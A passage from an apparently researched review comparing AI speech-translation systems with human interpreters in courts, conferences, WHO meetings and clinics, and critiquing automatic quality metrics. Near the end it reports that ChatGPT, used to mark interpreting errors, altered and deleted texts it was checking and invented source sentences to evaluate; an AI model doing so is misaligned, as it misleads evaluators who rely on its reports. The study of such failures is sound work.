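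*The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories*, on the interpreter's blog rpstranslations (2026), describes a Pennsylvania case involving speech. In December 2018, a state trooper and Vismani Canales Carmenates passed a phone back and forth and spoke into Google Translate. The program didn't translate some of the long answers at all, and it translated another answer as "you already see the see a bear for the girl the suitcase". The trooper had professionally translated consent forms in his car but didn't use them. In 2021 the Pennsylvania Superior Court upheld a ruling excluding the evidence, because Carmenates had not knowingly and voluntarily agreed to the search.

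Both drivers could challenge the translation later, but in a trial a later challenge may come too late. Tuck (2010), in *Preserving Facts, Form, and Function*, points out that American courts expect lawyers to object to interpreting errors promptly, although the lawyers may not notice them. In one murder trial, a deaf witness testified that the victim's girlfriend had been asleep, but the interpreters reported that the witness herself had been asleep. The English made sense, so it would not have alerted a lawyer who couldn't follow the signing.

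For witnesses like this one, Tuck proposes recording the testimony on video without the jury present, so both sides can correct the interpretation before jurors see it. Courts could do the same with testimony translated by an AI system. For police interviews, the system would need to save the original speech and all the text and audio it gave each person, a record the Kansas court did not have.

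## Human and machine interpreters marked by experts

Few researchers have had the same experts mark interpreters and AI systems on the same speech. Ding names a 2021 comparison by Fantinuoli and Prandi as the closest precedent for a larger study of 2026. In the 2021 test, professional interpreters were easier to understand than the software, while the software conveyed slightly more of the information. The test used five two-minute extracts, each with a different interpreter, so one interpreter's poor performance could have changed the result. Experts have since marked more interpreters, more systems and more kinds of speech, and the systems have scored anywhere from near the top of the human range to far below it.

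### A prepared speech and an interview

Ding compared five commercial systems with 14 professional interpreters and 12 advanced students, all interpreting simultaneously from English into Chinese. The prepared speech was an October 2023 address on AI by Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister. The spontaneous one was a January 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. Ding slowed both recordings by 10% and took two consecutive parts of about seven minutes from each. Every person and every system translated all four parts, and the interpreters had a live English transcript for half of them.

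Two conference interpreters with more than 15 years' experience marked the interpretations. They divided each part into about 25 key-message segments, each containing one core message and its supporting details. An error was major if it left the listener with a wrong or missing core message, and minor if the message still came across. The score, where lower is better, is the number of major errors plus one fifth of the number of minor errors. Ding took this ratio from the answers of ten working interpreters.

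| | Speech, part 1 | Speech, part 2 | Interview, part 1 | Interview, part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals (average) | 11.1 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 9.1 |
| Students (average) | 19.3 | 16.6 | 11.8 | 15.7 |
| System B | 7.0 | 7.0 | 14.4 | 17.4 |
| System E | 8.8 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 14.4 |
| System C | 10.4 | 15.8 | 15.0 | 18.2 |
| System D | 26.2 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 23.4 |
| System A | 29.8 | 34.8 | 20.8 | 22.4 |

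On the speech, System B did better than 22 of the 26 people in the first part and 21 in the second. On the interview, it did better than only three in the first part and six in the second. When Ding ranked people and systems together, the systems fell by an average of 7.8 places between the speech and the interview. This average understates the drop for the better systems, because Systems A and D were already at the bottom. The other three fell about 13 places on average, and System B fell from between fifth and sixth place to twenty-third.

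The drop occurred both because System B's score worsened, from 7.0 to an average of 15.9, and because the professionals' score improved, from 10.5 to 8.5 (lower is better). The interpreters seem to have found Amodei's interview easier than Sunak's speech, even though Amodei spoke faster, probably because a speech written in advance packs more into each sentence. They also learned the topic only on arrival and received no text. Under the conference interpreters' code, they should get any text that a speaker will read out, so a team with Sunak's script might have beaten System B comfortably.

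A highly ranked system can still translate poorly. In the second part of the speech, System B made five major errors in about 25 segments, so roughly one key message in five was wrong or missing. It made eleven major errors in the first part of the interview.

Ding used only one recording of each kind of speech, so the contrast could come from the speaker, the pace or the back-and-forth of an interview rather than from spontaneity. Both men are native English speakers with standard accents, which suits speech recognition. Ding also scored only the final text on screen, so the systems were not penalized for delay or for wrong words that they displayed and then replaced.

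The marking was more careful than in most such studies, but not fully blind. The two raters scored the machine transcripts mixed in with anonymous human ones, though they could probably recognise the worst machine output, especially from the interview. One rater was Ding, and both knew some of the interpreters. In a trial on five human performances, their agreement on meaning was 0.97, where 1 is perfect, but with so few performances the true figure could be as low as 0.74.

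### Similar totals, opposite errors

In the second part of the speech, System B scored 7.0 and interpreter 028, one of the eight best, scored 6.6. Ding's error counts show how differently they reached those totals. The row for other minor errors is calculated from the totals.

| Errors | System B | Interpreter 028 |
|---|---|---|
| Major distortions | 4 | 0 |
| Major omissions | 1 | 2 |
| Minor distortions | 9 | 4 |
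| Minor omissions | 0 | 17 |
| Other minor errors | 1 | 2 |
| Score | 5 + 10 ÷ 5 = 7.0 | 2 + 23 ÷ 5 = 6.6 |

Distortions make up 13 of the system's 15 errors, and omissions make up 19 of the interpreter's 25. When Sunak listed the growth, jobs and change that AI would bring, interpreters often dropped one of the three, while the best systems generally kept them all. A Chinese listener relying on interpreter 028 would have missed many details and two key messages. A reader relying on System B would have received almost everything, but four key messages would have been wrong and the reader would have had no way to identify them.

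These two outcomes score nearly the same because a major omission and a major distortion each count as one. If major distortions counted double, System B would score 11.0 and the interpreter would stay at 6.6. If only major errors counted, System B would beat 15 of the 26 people on this part instead of 21, so its advantage on the speech depends partly on how much a listener minds losing small details.

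Ding argues that distortions are more dangerous than omissions, because an omission only withholds information while a distortion gives false information without warning. Ding did not test this on listeners. The claim is surely right in many cases, but an omission can also mislead, as when "stop and call us" reaches a patient as "call us".

Interpreters also don't all limit their omissions to what matters least. On the second part of the speech, the eight best participants omitted an average of 1.5 key messages each, while the eight worst omitted nine. Choosing what to drop under pressure is a skill, and the weaker performers, most of them students, had much less of it.

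*Simultaneous Interpreting and AI Text-Mediated Output* (Ioannidis, 2026) found a similar contrast in three European Parliament speeches totalling about 17 minutes. The official interpretation into Greek contained 49 errors, of which 31 were omissions. The machine version contained 28 errors, none of them omissions, but it had more mistranslations than the interpretation (10 against 8), more wrong terms (5 against 2) and more errors of tone or social convention (11 against 0). Major errors were about equally common, with four in the interpretation and three in the machine version.

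In this comparison, Ioannidis ran DeepL's text translator on automatic transcripts of the speeches. DeepL had whole sentences and no time pressure, so it could hardly omit anything by falling behind. Ioannidis presents it as a best case for the translation step of a cascade, and the comparison can't show what a live system would have left out.

The marking scheme also sharpened the contrast between human and machine. When a speaker described "a dizzying array" of violations in Hungary, DeepL left out "dizzying", but Ioannidis counted such losses as shifts in meaning or tone, not as omissions. The scheme has no category for additions. In one speech, the interpreter thanked the Commission for being there "at least", words the speaker had not used. Ioannidis praises the change for bringing out the speaker's criticism of the absent Council, but a court examiner would call it an addition. Ioannidis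 was also the only person marking, so it is not known how far another rater would have agreed.

In the Surrey mock trial, Braun and Singureanu deducted more for omissions than for distortions when their system worked consecutively, and more for distortions when it worked simultaneously. The contrast between human omission and machine distortion therefore fits continuous speech, where the system can keep producing words. In an exchange of short turns, a system may miss a whole question, and there is no reason to suppose that it will be the least important one.

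### Errors of hearing and errors of sense

After the blind marking, Ding's raters compared each major machine error with the English transcript the system had displayed. If the Chinese followed a mistake in the transcript, such as a wrong word or a misplaced full stop, they attributed the error to speech recognition.

In the second part of the speech, recognition errors accounted for between 62.5% and 87.9% of each system's major errors, including four of System B's five. In the first part of the interview, they accounted for 94.4% of System D's major errors and 83.3% of System A's, but only 18.2% of System B's (two of eleven) and 27.3% of System C's (three of eleven). Perfect recognition would therefore have prevented most of System B's major errors in the speech but few of those in the interview.

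When Sunak spoke of "raw computing power", two systems misrecognised "raw" as "rule" and "real", and translated those words. When Amodei said that the "march" of AI progress had been constant, the recogniser had the right word, but four of the five systems translated it as the month. None of the 26 people made that mistake. None of the five systems' translations showed who was speaking. When Amodei thanked the interviewer for having him and the interviewer replied "Not at all", System B ran the two remarks together and produced Chinese that gave thanks for not having to attend in person.

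These percentages warrant some caution. The raters knew by then which system they were examining, and a system may not have translated from the transcript it displayed. At least one of the five may be an end-to-end model. The counts are also small enough that a single error moves System B's share in the speech by 20 percentage points.

The number of recognition errors is also a poor measure of how serious they are. Ioannidis traced only two of DeepL's 28 errors to the transcript, but one of them turned the Court of Justice of the European Union into a "General Audit Office".

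### A live event in Warsaw

Ding and Ioannidis used recordings of past events, but Korybski, Figiel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimenting with Machine Interpreting in the PL-EN Language Pair*, staged a real event at the University of Warsaw in June 2025. After an introduction in Polish, a bilingual specialist in Japanese history and culture gave a 40-minute lecture in English without reading from a script, then took questions in Polish. Two EU-accredited interpreters, two final-year students and two commercial systems interpreted in parallel. The companies behind the systems supplied technical support on the day and asked to remain anonymous.

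Two evaluators counted omissions, additions, substitutions and grammatical errors in three samples.

| Sample | Source words | Accredited interpreters | Students | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish to English | 899 | 5 | 8 | 20 | 19 |
| English to Polish | 667 | 4 | 14 | 18 | 17 |
| Polish to English | 507 | 2 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| All | 2,073 | 11 | 27 | 53 | 51 |

The systems made nearly five times as many errors as the accredited interpreters and about twice as many as the students. The three groups ranked the same in all three samples, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the result comes from only one event and one pair of interpreters at each level.

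The two accredited interpreters made surprisingly few errors in total, 11 in what must have been about a quarter of an hour of speech. Professionals in the earlier study of remote conference interpreting by Rodríguez González and colleagues made about 32 in five minutes. The Warsaw evaluators, who deliberately used a quick method, were probably counting only fairly noticeable errors. The comparison within the study is still sound if they were equally lenient with everyone, but Korybski and colleagues do not say that they hid the origin of the transcripts from the evaluators. They also conclude that a larger share of the machine errors were major, but give no numbers for severity or for each type of error, so readers can't use the study to test the contrast between omission and distortion.

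Its examples show both faults. In the story of a Japanese woman who kills herself after her child is taken away, the first system translated the child's removal as "They receive the Japanese" and ended with "he commits suicide". The second system read a punctuation mark aloud as "dot". The lecturer began to misquote an American claim, apologized, and started again with "The Pacific is our ocean." Translated back from Polish, the second system's version included "America is sorry. Please circumnavigate the Pacific, it is our ocean." The first system reduced the whole sentence to the Polish word for "one".

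The accredited interpreters waited a moment and delivered only the corrected quotation. Korybski and colleagues call this an effective edition, a change that helps the listener, and report ten from the interpreters for every one from the machines. Ding's raters also marked systems down for carrying repetitions such as "I think, I think" into Chinese, but in a separate score for language quality. On that score, the professionals averaged between 70 and 75, and the best system on each part got between 55 and 70. No system outscored any of the 26 people on the interview.

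Conference interpreters marked the output in these studies by conference standards, and gave credit for tidying up a speaker's hesitation. Such tidying would be hard to defend in court, so an evaluator choosing a system for hearings would have to reverse some of these marks, and the human lead on that point might shrink. It would not disappear, because a system that turns an apology into "America is sorry" hasn't preserved the hesitation either.

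### Eighteen speeches at the World Health Assembly

The lowest marks come from a World Health Organization (WHO) test of Wordly, a commercial cascade system, described in *Report on WORDLY AI Interpretation* (2025). WHO staff had asked whether AI could replace interpreters at meetings that were short of money. WHO's interpreters chose 18 speeches from the May 2024 World Health Assembly, three in each of the organization's six official languages, and had Wordly translate each speech into the other five. The speeches averaged just under three minutes. WHO interpreters and translators graded the 90 resulting interpretations segment by segment, with help from a current and a former interpreting teacher at the University of Geneva.

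The average grade was 46%, against a pass mark of 75%. Only an Australian speech interpreted from English into French reached the pass mark, with 83%. The lowest grade was 5%, for an interpretation from French into Arabic. Graders also noted every "reputational risk", meaning an error that could ridicule or offend a speaker, a country or WHO, or disrupt the meeting. They found 228 in all, with at least one in every interpretation. A single reputational risk was grounds for elimination, so every interpretation failed, including the French version of the Australian speech.

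Some errors were absurd, such as Greece becoming "Chris" and Haiti becoming "Heidy". Others would have been easy to believe. In French and Russian, a fall in maternal mortality "by about 70%" became a fall "to about 70%", and in Arabic, hepatitis became Ebola. When Spain's delegate referred to terrorist attacks by Hamas, the AI transcript named the United States instead. Output into English had the highest average grade, 51%, but also the most reputational risks. This may be because people are more likely to understand a false statement when the translation is clearer.

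Wordly also left things out. It sometimes lagged by more than 32 seconds, and the last sentences of a speech did not always reach the listeners. These omissions were unrelated to how important the content was, and delegates often say what their country wants at the end of a speech.

In one speech per language, Wordly had to detect the language when the English-speaking chair handed over to the next delegate. It took a sentence or two to switch, and it also interpreted the chair from English into English, often inaccurately. These speeches averaged 40%, compared with 48% for those where the graders had set the source language beforehand. The two groups contained different speeches, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to language detection.

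Results depended more on the individual speech than on its speed. Spain's speech was the fastest, at 185 words per minute, and averaged 65% across the five target languages. Belarus's was the slowest, at 113, and averaged 49%. Uzbekistan's, at a moderate 123, averaged only 17%. The target language was not decisive either, since averages ranged only from 40% into Chinese to 51% into English.

The test's main weakness is that no human interpreter was marked, so nobody knows what a person would have scored on the same scale. WHO deliberately picked speeches full of figures, acronyms, regional accents and cultural references. An interpreter might also have struggled with the Senegalese delegate, who spoke nervously at 176 words per minute in an accent WHO calls particularly challenging. The graders were also judging a possible replacement for some of their own colleagues, and where none of them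 knew both languages, they relied on an English translation. For one Chinese speech, they graded all five versions without checking the source, so those marks show only whether the output made sense.

Still, a fairer test would be unlikely to reverse the result. A stricter grader might lower a score from 75 to 65, but not to 46, and substituting Ebola for hepatitis is a mistake no matter who grades it. WHO concluded that the system was unfit for meetings with outsiders. It allowed AI interpretation in internal meetings and recommended that staff who understand the languages be present.

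### Doctors' instructions in six languages

Feinberg and colleagues compared Google Translate's speech mode with medical interpreters in *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, published in August 2026. They took 14 passages of physicians' speech, averaging 78.5 words, from recordings of outpatient visits and left in the "ums" and false starts. The app and one interpreter per language translated all 14 into each of six languages, producing 84 app translations and 84 human ones.

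Professional translators who had not seen the originals translated everything back into English. Researchers compared the result with what the physician had said, and a clinician with 25 years' experience decided which discrepancies mattered medically. The clinician didn't know a passage's language or whether it came from the app. The clinician did not consider "swelling" in place of "cyst" clinically significant. In a more serious case, part of a medication instruction changed from "Every morning even if you don't have a headache" to "If you don't have a headache every morning."

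| Language | App: clinically wrong, out of 14 | Interpreter: clinically wrong, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |
| All | 28 of 84 (33.3%) | 4 of 84 (4.8%) |

The app was clinically wrong in 14.3% of passages in Spanish and Vietnamese and 42.9% of passages in the four less common languages. A clinic that tested it only in Spanish could therefore greatly underestimate the risk of using it with a Burmese patient.

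However, the interpreters worked from the original recordings, while an investigator read the passages aloud into an iPhone for the app. A deliberate reading close to the microphone is probably easier to recognise than a physician talking across an examination room, so this difference is more likely to have helped the app than harmed it.

The coding is a more serious problem. Two researchers first coded the same 20 passages and agreed well (a kappa of 0.85). After that, each coded only one side of the comparison. If the researcher who coded the app's translations was stricter, the app would look worse for that reason alone. The clinician's blind review doesn't fully correct for this, because the clinician saw only passages that a researcher had already flagged. Back-translation also adds uncertainty, since a translator can introduce an error or correct one.

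The published test statistics are also inconsistent. The abstract gives 19.78 for linguistic errors and 45.07 for clinical ones, while the body gives 7.12 and 24.00. Only the body's figures fit the error counts. McNemar's test, which Feinberg and colleagues describe, counts only the passages where either the app or the interpreter was wrong, but not both. With 28 clinical errors by the app and 4 by the interpreter, it can't produce a value above 24. A value of exactly 24 means that the app alone was wrong in 24 cases, both were wrong in four, and the interpreter alone was never wrong. This result is more striking than the percentages.

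The counts for the app's Burmese translations are also odd, with eight clinically wrong passages but only four linguistically wrong ones. This is impossible if the clinician reviewed only passages with a linguistic error. Feinberg and colleagues also write that nearly half of all incorrect translations had clinical implications, yet the 32 clinical errors are 71% of the 45 linguistic errors in their table. Perhaps the linguistic column leaves out either the partial errors or the total ones. The linguistic rates, 33.3% for the app and 20.2% for the interpreters, are therefore best left aside until someone explains the column.

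The clinical difference is harder to dismiss. It would disappear only if the researcher who coded the interpreters had missed about two dozen errors serious enough to concern a clinician, which is unlikely given the agreement on the first 20 passages. The interpreters had taken a four-week course and had no national certification, so they weren't an elite group either. But with only one interpreter per language, each language's results partly reflect that person. The Amharic interpreter made three of the four clinical errors, and the gap in Amharic might have been much wider with a different interpreter. The 4.8% figure also can't be compared with the rates from recorded visits, which use different units and thresholds.

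### Why the studies disagree

Ding's best system outperformed most of the interpreters on a prepared speech, while both systems in Warsaw did far worse than students. The kind of speech may partly explain the difference. The Warsaw lecturer spoke without a script and her audience asked questions, so the event was closer to Ding's interview than to Sunak's address. If so, the two results are consistent. The kind of speech explains Fantinuoli and Prandi's results less well, because four of their five extracts were impromptu and the machine still conveyed about as much information as the interpreters. Ding suggests that the language pair, the generation of system or the particular material could account for this.

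Differences between products are at least as large. On the second part of the speech, System A scored 34.8 and System B scored 7.0, although ordinary customers could use both on the same day. Ding emphasised the best systems because buyers can choose them. But buyers need a test to find out which system is best, and the ranking can change with the material. System E, not System B, did best on the second part of the interview.

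In the clinical study, the app's results varied by language, from two bad passages in Spanish to eight in Burmese. Ding's study tested English and Chinese, which are among the most heavily used languages in the world, so we shouldn't expect System B's result on Sunak's speech to carry over to Amharic.

These evaluations all predate DeepL's Aure v2, which launched in late November 2026. WHO reported in 2025, and Korybski and colleagues tested their systems in June of that year. Ding tested systems in early 2026, as did Feinberg and colleagues. Newer systems may well make fewer errors, but claims about them need the same scrutiny. Ding notes that Cheng and colleagues announced human parity in 2024 for a system translating largely unprepared speech between English and Chinese. They took their human level from a threshold in earlier literature, and no interpreter had worked on the same speeches.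 Pan and Seeber (2026) compared four systems with professionals on the same re-enacted conference scenes, in five target languages, but they scored the machines with automatic measures rather than expert raters.

Vendors may not have objective evaluations of their own services. The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, asked providers of AI interpretation about the quality of their services, and none of those it contacted could supply one.

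## Automatic scores and what they miss

Expert marking can take more than a hundred hours for a few short speeches. Developers who change their software every week can't wait that long, so they mostly grade its output automatically. According to Downie and Moorkens, the first automatic scores were meant only to tell developers quickly whether a change had improved their system. Researchers now also apply such scores to interpreting by both people and machines. The scores discussed here compare written texts, so evaluators must first transcribe any spoken output.

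### Counting shared words

The best-known score, BLEU, dates from 2002 and needs a reference translation. A program works out what share of the words in the output also appear in the reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. The formula is:

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼ × 100

Here p₁ to p₄ are the four shares, and B is a penalty for output shorter than the reference. For an output of c words and a reference of r words, B is e^(1 − r/c) if c < r and 1 otherwise. BLEU uses only arithmetic and is not trained to predict anything.

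Suppose the reference translation of the nurse's instruction, glossed in English, is "Take fifteen millilitres at night, and if you get a rash, stop and call us." With punctuation and capitalization ignored, four possible outputs would score as follows.

| Output, in English gloss | Fault | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| "Take fifty millilitres at night, and if you get a rash, stop and call us." | Wrong dose | 87 |
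| "Take fifteen millilitres at night, and if you get a rash, call us." | "Stop" missing | 75 |
| "Take fifteen millilitres at night for a week, and if you get a rash, stop and call us." | Invented time limit | 72 |
| "At night take fifteen millilitres, and if a rash appears, stop and call us." | None | 31 |

The version with the wrong dose scores highest because it differs from the reference by only one word, while the only safe version scores lowest because it uses a different word order. Evaluators normally calculate BLEU over a whole text, which reduces some of these distortions, but Downie and Moorkens report that BLEU still tends to agree poorly with human judgments. They quote the advice "Do not use BLEU" from a 2021 paper by prominent machine translation researchers.

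BERTScore is designed to compare words by meaning instead of spelling. It uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that reflects how the word is used in its context, then matches each word in the output with the closest one in the reference. "Phone" can therefore score well where the reference has "call". But "fifteen" and "fifty" also appear in similar contexts, so BERTScore may count them as a close match too.

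### Predicting what a human rater would say

The widely used 2022 version of COMET, described in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025), converts the source, the output and a reference into numerical representations and combines them into a single score. Its developers trained it to predict the ratings that people had given to earlier machine translations, many of them from contests held between 2017 and 2019. A sister model, COMETKiwi, was trained on the same ratings but uses only the source and the output, so it is a form of quality estimation and can run while people are using a translation system. Scores for both usually fall between 0 and 1, though many researchers multiply them by 100.

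COMET can only reflect how raters scored similar sentences in its training data, and few of those sentences came from a clinic or a court. It has no rule that an error in a dose or a negation matters more than an error in an adjective.

Braun and Singureanu illustrate COMET's advantage over BLEU with a French translation in which a suspect leaves at 20:45 instead of 22:45. They describe the BLEU score as moderately high and the COMET score as low, but give no numbers. Their results from the mock trial are less reassuring than this example.

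A later model, xCOMET, also marks words that seem wrong and labels the severity of each error. Its developers trained it on quality ratings and on translations in which annotators had marked errors. Later metrics include large language models further trained on human ratings, such as MetricX-25, which builds on Google's Gemma 3.

Evaluators can also prompt a general-purpose language model to score translations without such training. GEMBA-MQM, cited in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), prompts GPT-4 to mark errors with their type and severity, then turns the list into a score. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) ask OpenAI's GPT-5.4 only for a score, without a list of errors or a justification, which keeps the cost down.

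| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it was trained to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Output, reference | One score | Nothing |
| COMET | Source, output, reference | One score | Human quality ratings |
| COMETKiwi | Source, output | One score | Human quality ratings |
| xCOMET | Source, output, optional reference | A score and marked errors | Human ratings and marked errors |
| Prompted language model | Instructions, source, output, optional reference | A score, a list of errors, or both | Text in general |

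Unlike COMET, language models can explain their judgments. But Braun and Singureanu rate them as less stable and harder to reproduce, so an evaluator who asks the same question twice may get different answers.

### The annual contests

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest for these methods. Entrants score the same translations, and the organisers compare their scores with human annotations. In 2025 they tested 48 scoring methods on 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems in each. For most pairs, annotators marked the errors in a passage and then rated it from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect"). Some passages were transcripts of videos, but none came from live interpreting.

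Lavie and colleagues found that large language models were best at telling which of two translation systems was better overall. They were worse at judging individual passages, where the top three groups were led by YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore. These three metrics compare the output with a reference and were not trained on human ratings. chrF does little more than count shared runs of letters. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and say it needs more analysis. Passage length may partly explain it, since the 2025 passages were longer than those in earlier years. A hospital choosing a product needs the overall comparison, but a nurse checking whether one instruction is safe needs a judgment of that passage.

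Marking the exact errors was harder still. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that the best methods, all based on language models, scored only 9–13% on character F1, compared with 47% for human annotators. Character F1 compares the letters that a program marks with those that a person marked. It is a harsh measure. If an annotator marks "fifty" and a program marks "fifty millilitres", the program has found the wrong dose but scores only 45%. Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026), in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, point out that researchers have no established way to measure how well a program detects errors. The gap between programs and human annotators is too large to be an effect of the measure alone, but the low scores don't mean that programs miss nine errors in ten. More encouragingly, *Large Language Models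 for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* found that models agree with people better on major errors than on minor ones.

The 2025 contest also included test sets designed to expose weaknesses in the scoring methods. Some methods gave good scores to fluent text that had nothing to do with the source. This is a serious flaw for speech translation, because invented sentences are often fluent. The scores also agreed poorly with human judgments for languages with little training data, so a clinic would have the least reason to trust the scores for patients who speak those languages, which the systems probably also translate worst.

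WMT26 (2026), held in Budapest in October, covered 21 language pairs and added a more practical task, in which entrants had to say whether a passage was free of errors and could be released without a human check. The organisers also stopped commissioning reference translations from scratch, and instead had people correct machine output or generated the references automatically. A high score against such a reference may partly reflect similarity to another machine's output.

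The organisers' report on the scoring contest, which *Hy-MT3* (2026) cites, is subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". If this holds for speech, a hospital could run a scoring model on its own computers instead of sending patients' words to an outside company.

Deciding that a passage is free of errors requires a cut-off. Garland and Berger, who entered this task, tuned their method on earlier data in which a passage counted as clean if annotators had marked no error and rated it at least 85. They looked for a cut-off that could shift slightly without changing the results much, because the human annotation method was new and they couldn't know how strict it would be. The contest measures success with a coefficient that balances both kinds of mistake, passing a flawed passage and flagging a clean one. A clinic would need a stricter cut-off, since reviewing a correct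 instruction takes a few minutes but passing a wrong dose could injure someone.

### What the Surrey court outputs scored

Braun and Singureanu scored the output from their mock trial with several automatic metrics. The results below also include BLEURT, which compares the output with a reference and was trained on human ratings and artificial errors.

| What the speaker said | What the system produced, in English gloss | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
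|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Where had you been earlier that day?" | Nothing | 0 | 7 | 36 |
| "Can you tell the court whether you have children?" | "Children." | 57 | 16 | 40 |
| "What did you do before picking up the clothes?" | "A kind-of of re-copying of hini." | 64 | 24 | 28 |
| "How did you come to be in possession of the bag?" | "Probably will come the in-between-thing, the possession of the bag, me." | 69 | 36 | 43 |
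| The sentence on the presumption of innocence | "... not guilty than and until the evidence pleases you ..." | 81 | 62 | 60 |
| "What did the officer say or do when you woke up?" | "When did you wake up?" | 77 | 63 | 76 |
| "Thank you. You may read it." | "Thank you. Maybe you read it." | 84 | 80 | 92 |

Silence scored 36 because COMET's scale doesn't start at zero in practice. The translation company Translated notes in *MT quality evaluation in the age of LLM based MT* that an empty translation can score around 0.32, or 32 on the scale used here. Anyone who knows this would recognise 36 as a failure, but averaging hides it. If nine questions score 80 and the system is silent on the tenth, the average is 75.6, which looks like slightly weaker translation rather than a missing question.

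The score of 92 is worse because nothing in the output looks wrong. English "may" can express permission or possibility, and the system translated it as possibility, but almost everything else in the sentence matches and the Romanian is fluent. The harm may be slight, since a witness holding a document could probably guess what to do. But 92 is well above the average of 80.7 for the system's best condition, so an evaluator using scores to find errors would have had no reason to check this sentence. The changed question about the officer could do more harm, yet that output scored 76, above the average of 69.1 for consecutive translation in that direction.

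Averages over whole conditions agreed better with the human marking.

| | Simultaneous, English to Romanian | Consecutive, English to Romanian | Consecutive, Romanian to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTR accuracy (human) | 93.63% | 91.14% | 87.62% |
| COMET | 80.7 | 69.1 | 63.0 |
| BLEURT | 69.9 | 56.2 | 39.4 |
| BERTScore | 84.7 | 71.1 | 60.6 |

All three scores ranked the conditions in the same order as the human raters. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since two unrelated rankings of three items agree one time in six. The sizes of the gaps also differed, with the human marks falling most between the second and third conditions and COMET falling most between the first and second. Braun and Singureanu also describe their COMET score inconsistently, in one place as comparing only the source and the output and in another as also using a reference.

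### Do the scores agree with people who judge interpreting?

Wang and Fantinuoli (2024) ran an early test in *Exploring the Correlation between Human and Machine Evaluation of Simultaneous Speech Translation*. Three professional interpreters and a system made by KUDO, where Fantinuoli worked, translated 12 English speeches into Spanish. Nine interpreters and nine other bilinguals rated the accuracy of a two-minute extract from each without knowing which version came from the machine. Wang and Fantinuoli then asked GPT-3.5 to rate, from 1 to 5, how similar each source segment was to its translation. Its ratings correlated more closely with the human ones than did scores from three other methods, which compared numerical representations of the two texts.

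However, the human raters barely agreed with one another. Their kappa was 0.096, close to the 0 expected by chance. This probably understates their agreement, because the statistic treats ratings of 4 and 5 as disagreeing as much as ratings of 1 and 6. Even so, the raters' average isn't a clear standard of accuracy for a program to match. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

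Wein et al. (2024) studied what happens when interpreters condense in *Barriers to Effective Evaluation of Simultaneous Interpretation*. They used 590 sentences from Italian speeches in the European Parliament, each with an official English translation as the reference, an interpreter's version, and a Google Translate version. They then had a language model summarise the Google versions and scored the results with an earlier version of MetricX.

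| Version | MetricX |
|---|---|
| Google Translate | 0.735 |
| Google Translate, summarised | 0.682 |
| Google Translate, paraphrased | 0.759 |
| Interpreters | 0.593 |
| Interpreters, hesitations removed | 0.622 |

Summarising lowered the MetricX score but paraphrasing didn't, so the metric penalised shortening rather than rewording. Scores fell further as more was cut, averaging 0.546 for sentences reduced to a quarter of the reference's length or less. Wein and colleagues argue that a summary that loses no meaning shouldn't score lower, though they admit they can't guarantee that theirs lost none.

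Human raters also scored the interpreters below the machine, so the automatic score was not simply unfair to them. The interpreters got 3.17 out of 4 for meaning and the machine got 3.75, even though the instructions let an output that dropped inessential content earn the second-highest grade. The raters found some loss of meaning in 350 of the interpreters' 590 sentences and 133 of the machine's. But the machine, Google Translate, worked from a transcript with no time pressure, so the comparison is weak evidence about live systems. A conference interpreter can reasonably object to the automatic score's penalty for condensing, but a court interpreter works under a rule that forbids condensing.

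On the interpreters' sentences, COMET scores correlated with the human ratings of meaning at 0.63 and BLEU scores at 0.40, where 1 would be perfect. When Wein and colleagues trained MetricX further on some of their own ratings, its correlation on the remaining sentences rose from 0.62 to 0.70. Evaluators who already have expert ratings for a particular kind of speech could do the same. Pan and Seeber also relied on automatic measures to compare four systems with professional interpreters, so their results need similar care wherever the interpreters condensed the speech.

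A trainer or a clinic can't learn what went wrong from a single score, so *Comparing Human and AI-Assisted Evaluation of Interpreting Performance* (Korybski, Broś and Szupica-Pyrzanowska, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT-4o could list the errors. Two trained annotators had already used NTR to mark errors in Polish interpretations of English speeches, and had settled their disagreements with the help of a conference interpreter. Before those discussions, the annotators' error lists overlapped well, with an F1 of 0.86 on a sample of 100 sentences.

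In the first trials, ChatGPT's lists of omissions came close to that level, with an F1 between 0.72 and 0.90. The results were much worse when Korybski and colleagues tried to repeat the procedure. When given one pair of texts at a time, ChatGPT found on average 40%, 35% and 48% of the annotators' errors in the three speeches, with results for single performances ranging from 0% to 85%. When they uploaded 40 pairs in one file, it altered and deleted parts of the texts it was supposed to check. They also built a custom version with detailed instructions and marked examples. It found 60% of the errors in its first text, but then averaged 7% on six texts when working sentence by sentence and 19% when working on whole texts. It also invented source sentences and evaluated them.

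ChatGPT also misjudged severity. In one case, an interpreter replaced specific information about type 2 diabetes with a general remark about being in a risk group. ChatGPT gave the error no severity and stated that the health risk was correct. However, it also found some errors that both annotators had missed, and these did not raise its overlap figures.

Korybski and colleagues ran the tests in 2025, and much better models are now available. The method also contributed to the failure, since the instructions seemed to lose their effect over a long conversation. An evaluator could start a fresh session for each pair of texts, which would resemble the successful first trials. But the study shows that one good demonstration isn't enough. A program used to mark a thousand consultations has to work as well on the last as on the first, and the only way to check is to have people mark some of the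 later ones too.

### Measuring quality or sorting output

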